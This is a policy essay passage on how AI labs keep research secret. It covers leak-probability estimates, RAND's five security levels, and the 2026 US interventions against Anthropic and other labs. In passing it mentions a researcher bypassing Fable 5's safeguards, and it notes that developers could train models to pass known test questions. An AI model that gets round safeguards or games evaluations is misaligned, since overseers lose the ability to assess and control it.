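The job-change figures are illustrative assumptions, not estimates. Ten departures a year is plausible, since SignalFire's retention figures imply that Anthropic lost about a tenth of its early hires each year, though many of them may not have joined rivals. Nobody has measured how often departing researchers pass techniques on. But for the three-year risk to be as low as Grimes's 0.1 percent, only about one in 24,000 of them could ever do it, which is hard to believe when rivals hire them for what they know.

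The calculation also assumes that people act independently, but colleagues with shared habits may not. If nobody who leaves half of all labs reveals anything, and each person who leaves the other half has a 20 percent chance of doing so, the average is still 10 percent, but the chance of a transfer within a year at a randomly chosen lab falls from 65 to 45 percent. A lab with strong norms of discretion may be much safer than the industry average suggests.

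Compartmentalization helps a great deal in this example. If only 20 people know the technique and they leave at the same rate, the three-year risk at 2 percent falls from 45 to 11 percent. Six months of paid leave before each new job, where the law allows it, lowers the risk only from 45 to about 40 percent, though the knowledge people bring with them is older by then.

Researchers' support for secrecy also makes a large difference. If the chance that each person talks rises from 2 to 10 percent, a secret that would probably have lasted three years will almost certainly leak within that time.

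### How quickly open models catch up

Another way to judge how well labs keep secrets is to see how soon others match their results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares the most capable models with the best open ones, whose weights anyone can download. In 2026 it estimated that the open models were about four months behind.

This lag can differ from how long a technique stays secret, because competitors can close the gap without a leak. They may discover the same technique independently, or read about a similar one in papers such as DeepSeek's reports on its V3 and R1 models. They can also use distillation, training a model on another model's answers, which copies some of what that model can do without revealing how its makers trained it.

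Seeing that a technique works can also be enough to make rivals look for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 the following January. That gap was also about four months, and it can be explained without assuming that an OpenAI employee leaked the technique.

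Sytsma (2026) notes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that reproducing an AI capability also tends to get cheaper once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Leaks are only one of the ways that knowledge can spread.

The lag could also make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because it is measured between models, and a lab may use a technique internally for months before releasing a model that depends on it. If the lab had used the technique for six months before the release, an open model that caught up four months after the release would be ten months behind on the technique. The lag could make secrets look longer-lived too, because a thief who lacked chips might steal a technique on the first day and still take years to build anything with it.

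Independent discovery also limits how much a lab gains from keeping its staff quiet. Suppose, as another pure assumption, that each year there is a 40 percent chance that some rival finds the technique by itself. Even with perfect secrecy, the lab would have only a 22 percent chance of still being the only one to know it after three years. If ten people also left each year, each with a 2 percent chance of talking, that would fall by nearly half, to 12 percent.

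### RAND's five security levels

For a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists what it would take to protect algorithmic insights against different attackers. Twenty participants filled in worksheets, and ten of them met for a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They judged whether each kind of attacker could carry out a given attack and whether particular defenses would help. RAND scored the answers, compared attackers' abilities with the strength of the defenses, and adjusted its proposed levels where the defenses looked too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts.

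Most participants specialized in security. RAND's breakdown of their expertise lists one person under AI research and one under AI safety. So the group probably knew more about what attackers can do than about how much research the defenses would prevent.

The levels build on one another, so a lab at level 4 also does everything required at levels 1 to 3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
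|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic monitoring of computers and networks |
| 2 | A skilled individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only within the teams that need it; training; exit procedures |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreement; screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behavior |
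| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Strict travel rules; reporting of relationships; review of publications and social media posts |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's full support | Government-style clearance; no remote work; housing on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say levels 1 to 4 are likely to stop the attackers they are designed for. They say only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

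Participants rated human channels as highly feasible for every attacker, even the amateur, so a lab that no foreign state has noticed still needs careful staff. Level 5 limits what any one person can take away in memory by barring everyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that this rule is particularly hard to follow in AI research.

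In their view, level 3 resembles what defense contractors do and would noticeably slow some work, while levels 4 and 5 would reshape how people do their jobs. Companies might need the government's help with vetting and secure buildings, and some of the preparation would take years. A researcher's acceptance of need-to-know rules at level 2 is therefore very weak evidence that she would accept level 5, even from an employer she likes.

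Some specialists with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against foreign states. The two groups largely agreed on the facts about the measures that would most damage productivity, but disagreed about whether the extra security justified the lost productivity, which depends on how valuable the insight is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave that judgment to the organizations that hold the insights.

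### Can companies do it alone?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, argued later that year that AI companies could fix their worst security weaknesses themselves, but only a government could protect their secrets from a determined state. A government can vet people intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on its intelligence agencies' knowledge of attackers. He thought thousands of people across the leading labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, although perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He also cited an unnamed security expert who believed that China could probably steal the most advanced model weights even after a private crash program to improve security, if it made the theft its top priority.

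Aschenbrenner's second argument is that a lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security loses ground to its competitors, even if the country would be better off with every lab doing the same. Companies have good reason to prevent losses to themselves but much less reason to pay to prevent losses to everyone else, which answers the common claim that they already have every reason to protect their own property.

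Arnold (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, although he has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy. He compares advanced AI labs to private nuclear facilities and proposes rules that depend on how dangerous a model is. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Companies with intermediate-risk models would have to disclose their safety tests, while the state enforced secrecy about particularly sensitive assets, such as weights and new algorithms. A new classification system would treat the most dangerous models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and staff would need clearances. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary.

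*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society, also concludes that labs face threats from states that no single company can handle. But three of its authors also worked on the RAND study of algorithmic insights, so the two publications are not independent. Three others work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and governments. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

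Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can easily check how much has already leaked. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that labs would leak crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in 2026, and the public still can't tell whether he was right. He expected American labs to pull far ahead if they kept their secrets, so he could take the small gap between open and closed models as confirmation, but independent discovery and distillation would explain the gap equally well.

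Aschenbrenner's own evidence supports one of the best replies to him, that private companies can protect secrets an employee could explain from memory. He notes that people at quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade, could give away their employer's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet these firms keep their secrets. The comparison is imperfect because trading firms often rely on long noncompetes, which California forbids, and foreign intelligence services probably care less about trading methods than about AI techniques.

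The government's record also weakens the case for relying on it. Aschenbrenner's examples of what foreign spies can do include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, and the atomic spies worked inside a military program. A government takeover would therefore not guarantee secrecy, though these cases don't show that companies would do better against the same attackers.

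Even if companies need help, that alone does not justify classifying their research. Gekker and colleagues recommend sharing classified warnings with labs, investing public money in security that no company could justify commercially, and adapting background checks for people with access to sensitive AI. Congress could also require every frontier lab to reach level 3. That would largely solve Aschenbrenner's incentive problem, since no lab would lose ground by complying, and researchers would still owe confidentiality to an employer. But a common standard would not stop a leading state willing to spend $1 billion, the case that worries Aschenbrenner and Arnold most.

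Strict secrecy could also slow research enough for the United States to lose its lead. Aschenbrenner answers that labs working at 90 percent of their normal speed would still be better off than labs that lost everything to thieves. Whether he is right depends on the size of the slowdown. If American labs were seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as jhallard estimated for early 2026, and Chinese labs kept up their pace without stealing anything, a 10 percent slowdown would erase the lead in almost six years. A 40 percent slowdown would do so in about a year and a half. Nobody has measured how much level 4 or 5 would slow a frontier lab, and the slowdown could well exceed 10 percent if clearance rules removed many of its foreign researchers.

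## Government restrictions on AI labs in 2026 and how companies and staff reacted

American officials intervened several times in 2026 at labs whose researchers had agreed only to an employer's secrecy rules. They restricted who could use certain models, tested new models under unpublished rules, and penalized a company for the limits it put on its product. As far as the public knows, they did not classify any lab's own research, so these interventions did not test classification itself. But the responses to them are the closest thing to direct evidence of how lab staff would react to state control.

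### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons began as a contract dispute, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company held a $200 million contract and insisted on its limits for both uses, while the Pentagon wanted terms allowing every lawful use. On February 27, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain.

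On March 3 Hegseth formally found under a 2018 procurement law that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon had also labeled Anthropic a risk under another statute, and the company challenged each label in a different court. On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside the label under that statute, which covers only sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On September 25 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the 2018 law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

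Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the 2018 law applies to anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" had to mean something hostile or deceptive, as the words around it do. She warned that the government could now penalize any contractor that enforced limits it disliked. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

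Neither label required an Anthropic researcher to keep a new secret or give up a project. The labels restricted the Pentagon and its contractors, and the ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude. Anthropic fought the government openly, and staff at rival labs supported it with letters and a legal brief. But the dispute was about weapons and surveillance, and Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the ban. An order that stopped Anthropic from selling to anyone would be much harder to resist.

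The two courts also seem to have disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. ETV Bharat reports that the California judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, whereas the appeals court saw only a contract dispute. Researchers who want to publicly criticize government policy can't be sure their employer won't suffer for it.

### Testing under unpublished rules

In an executive order on June 2, Trump set up voluntary testing of AI models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the order covers, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

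Companies had some influence over the terms. Officials had considered asking for access to AI models 90 days before launch, and some companies wanted 14, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Under the final order, officials request access up to 30 days before launch. Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's testing center early access, although the announcement disappeared from the department's website within days.

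Agreements like these let officials examine a model without classifying the company's techniques. But the government's test is classified, so a lab employee without a clearance presumably cannot see how officials scored a model she helped build.

The rules of the process are secret too. Officials finished the testing framework by August 1 but would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4 they previewed it for companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that they told the companies models with downloadable weights were exempt for now. They also said they would not publish the framework, which led to worries that companies outside the preview would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about,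 according to *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026).

In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favored the large companies that had read the framework. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place.

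A Semafor columnist partly defended the secrecy. He pointed out that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars or medicines, but thought the reviews mainly served to give the government an early look at new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass, but a much weaker reason to hide the rules. The White House has admitted that the rules are secret but has not explained why, which falls short of Dennis Thompson's standard for secret policies.

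OpenAI cooperated with the reviews by submitting its GPT-6 Astra model, and Sam Altman called the process "productive". He had been less happy in June, when the White House asked the company to release its GPT-5.6 models at first only to users the government had approved. OpenAI agreed, but said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

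Public praise from a company is weak evidence of support when the government can retaliate. PYMNTS, citing Politico, describes industry representatives who wanted clearer rules but feared that officials might impose export controls if they pressed for them. An adviser who works with the major labs said companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, meant for wider use. From then on, Anthropic needed a license to give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the controls were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI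 models*.

The license requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Permanent residents were probably exempt, as they are from other deemed export rules. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers and stopped its foreign staff from using them, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

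Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) instead cites suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic believed the problem was the weakness in Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

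The law firm Mayer Brown doubted that the Commerce Department had the power it claimed. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, according to the firm's Mondaq analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The department had also told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. A bill before Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that authority now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

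Officials had nevertheless found a quick way to control who inside a private lab could use its most advanced models, without owning the models, classifying anything or waiting for Congress. The order covered finished models but not the techniques behind them. As far as the published parts of the letter show, foreign researchers could still discuss training methods with their colleagues.

Staff learned little about the reasons for the order. NDTV's *“What To Believe?” US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, says that managers changed their explanation several times in the first week. Some employees heard that foreign companies could get access, while others heard that someone had found a serious vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one asked in an internal message. Another asked, "At what point does this just feel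 like they don't want us to exist?"

More than 150 cybersecurity experts signed a letter urging the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that the ban could help America's adversaries (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026).

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, saying that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He exempted those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement. Anthropic's foreign staff had therefore been cut off from Mythos 5 for two weeks. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, which stayed controlled until the department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's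 Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with an executive order, signed only four weeks earlier, that ruled out compulsory approval.

### Vetting foreign staff or excluding them

A week before the first letter, Trump had offered the labs help with the same security problem. On June 5, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave security agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies could share intelligence about threats, attack a company's models in joint exercises to find weaknesses, help vet its staff and support security research that no company could do alone. This is close to what Gekker and colleagues recommended. The deadline passed on October 3, and the memorandum does not require the agencies to say which companies accepted.

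The memorandum also says agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies bars suppliers from disabling or substantially changing a system the military relies on without the government's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* connects this to the Anthropic dispute. Vinh Nguyen, who used to lead AI adoption at the National Security Agency, writes there that the memorandum still does not settle who decides what the government may lawfully do with a model.

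Trump also ordered officials to start setting up a reserve of AI specialists outside government who could help with national security problems. Lab researchers might be able to join without leaving their jobs. If many joined, that would be better evidence that researchers are willing to work with the state than any open letter, especially if members needed security clearances.

Just Security describes how vetting might work at a lab. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would face questions about their travel, business interests and contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get checks modeled on those for a security clearance. Nationality alone would not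 decide most cases, but a Chinese employee could still be barred from some work, because the rules on military technology include a policy of refusing licenses for Chinese nationals.

California law makes it harder for companies to vet their employees. A company that hires an outside investigator to check an employee's background must tell her what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Just Security describes an arrangement in which the government would keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation.

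That would spare the company a legal problem, but a researcher could lose access to her work because of evidence that neither she nor her manager had seen. When the government refuses someone a clearance, it normally gives written reasons, as far as security allows, and a chance to appeal. A lab employee who failed an informal check would need the same protections, but the memorandum does not mention them.

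The Information reported that some officials had considered going much further by barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after the industry objected. Just Security, which relays the report, says the June 12 letter revived fears of such a ban. In October, Humans First, a private conservative-led campaign group, proposed export controls and visa restrictions in its platform, according to Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.

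### Documented and predicted reactions

Commentators made many predictions about what these measures would do, and it is easy to confuse the predictions with what happened.

| Government action | New limit on lab staff | Documented reaction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's risk label, March | None | Anthropic sued; staff at other labs supported it | Officials could penalize other suppliers for ordinary contract terms |
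| Executive order and testing framework, from June | None known | Companies bargained over the terms; OpenAI submitted a model | Companies that have not seen the rules may stay away |
| NSPM-11, June | Vetting, if a company asks for help | Unclear | Labs could keep foreign staff and reduce the risk of spying |
| Export letter, June | Foreign staff at Anthropic lost two models for about two weeks | Anthropic complied, objected and negotiated; staff were confused; a customer sued | Frontier AI would become unprofitable or even illegal to develop |
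| Proposed ban on foreign staff | None, because officials dropped it | The industry objected | Researchers would move to foreign competitors |

Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* made the most dramatic prediction, which assumed that the government would apply the same rule to every lab, but the government did not. Anthropic's staff worried that the order might derail the company's plan to go public, but Anthropic listed in November at a far higher valuation.

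The prediction that foreign researchers would leave remains untested. Eighteen days is too short for most people to find a new job, let alone move abroad, and researchers who began looking that month would have had little reason to tell a journalist. The messages that reporters saw came from a handful of people and show confusion and resentment, but not how many foreign employees thought of leaving. A lasting ban could do great damage, since roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a CSET estimate cited by Just Security.

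The year's better-known departures were about issues other than government restrictions. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the dangers of AI, and Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after fighting its deal with the Pentagon. Staff protested most visibly against military use. On the evidence so far, companies mostly complied with the restrictions, and their employees had little say.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that it did not mainly object to the state's authority. It complied with the June order the same day, while arguing that a narrow weakness did not justify withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Tom Tyler's research on legitimacy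 would predict this kind of complaint about unfair treatment. But a company facing prosecution has other reasons to sound reasonable, and its statement may not reflect what its researchers thought.

### Companies keep the secrets, and the state guards the edges

By the end of 2026, corporate and government systems of secrecy had begun to merge. Companies still decide which techniques are secret and contractually require their staff to protect them. The government offers to vet those staff, tests finished models, can restrict foreigners' access to the models, and prosecutes people who steal documents, such as Linwei Ding.

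On September 29 six companies signed a one-page White House accord on self-regulation, promising internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force first met in late October, with the task of considering whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

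On December 3, task force members met with the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The participants also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries affecting cryptography, which the government does not consider an immediate and widespread threat. A method of breaking codes would be an obvious candidate for classification if officials ever try to classify a lab's findings.

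Supporters of this mixed arrangement can argue that each side does what it does best. Researchers keep their choice of employer and their freedom to move to a rival. The government supplies what companies lack, including intelligence about foreign spies and the power to search and arrest. Companies can decline its help, at least in principle. The arrangement also avoids the constitutional fight that a law classifying private research would probably cause, and it can change as quickly as the technology does. As a small example, officials accepted a company's safeguards in the June 26 letter and let foreign employees back in without requiring a clearance for each one.

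Critics can reply that the arrangement is as opaque as the state and as prone to leaks as private companies. Formal classification has published rules and a way to contest decisions. The testing framework has no published rules, and foreign staff affected by the export letter had no hearing before they lost access. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) calls the result a "shadow AI policy" made through case-by-case interventions. Cooperation is also less voluntary than it looks if companies agree to one request because they fear a harsher one. Each new tester or outside auditor could also reveal what a lab is doing.

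Most of the government's faults come from how officials have run the arrangement and could be fixed. Officials could publish the testing rules, keeping only the questions secret, and give employees who fail vetting reasons and a chance to appeal. Mayer Brown suggests, in Mondaq's analysis, that the Commerce Department could publish a technical threshold for models that concern it, so companies would know in advance when they needed a license. The companies' weakness would be harder to remove, because nothing the government did in 2026 stops an American researcher who has passed every check from joining a competitor and explaining what she remembers.
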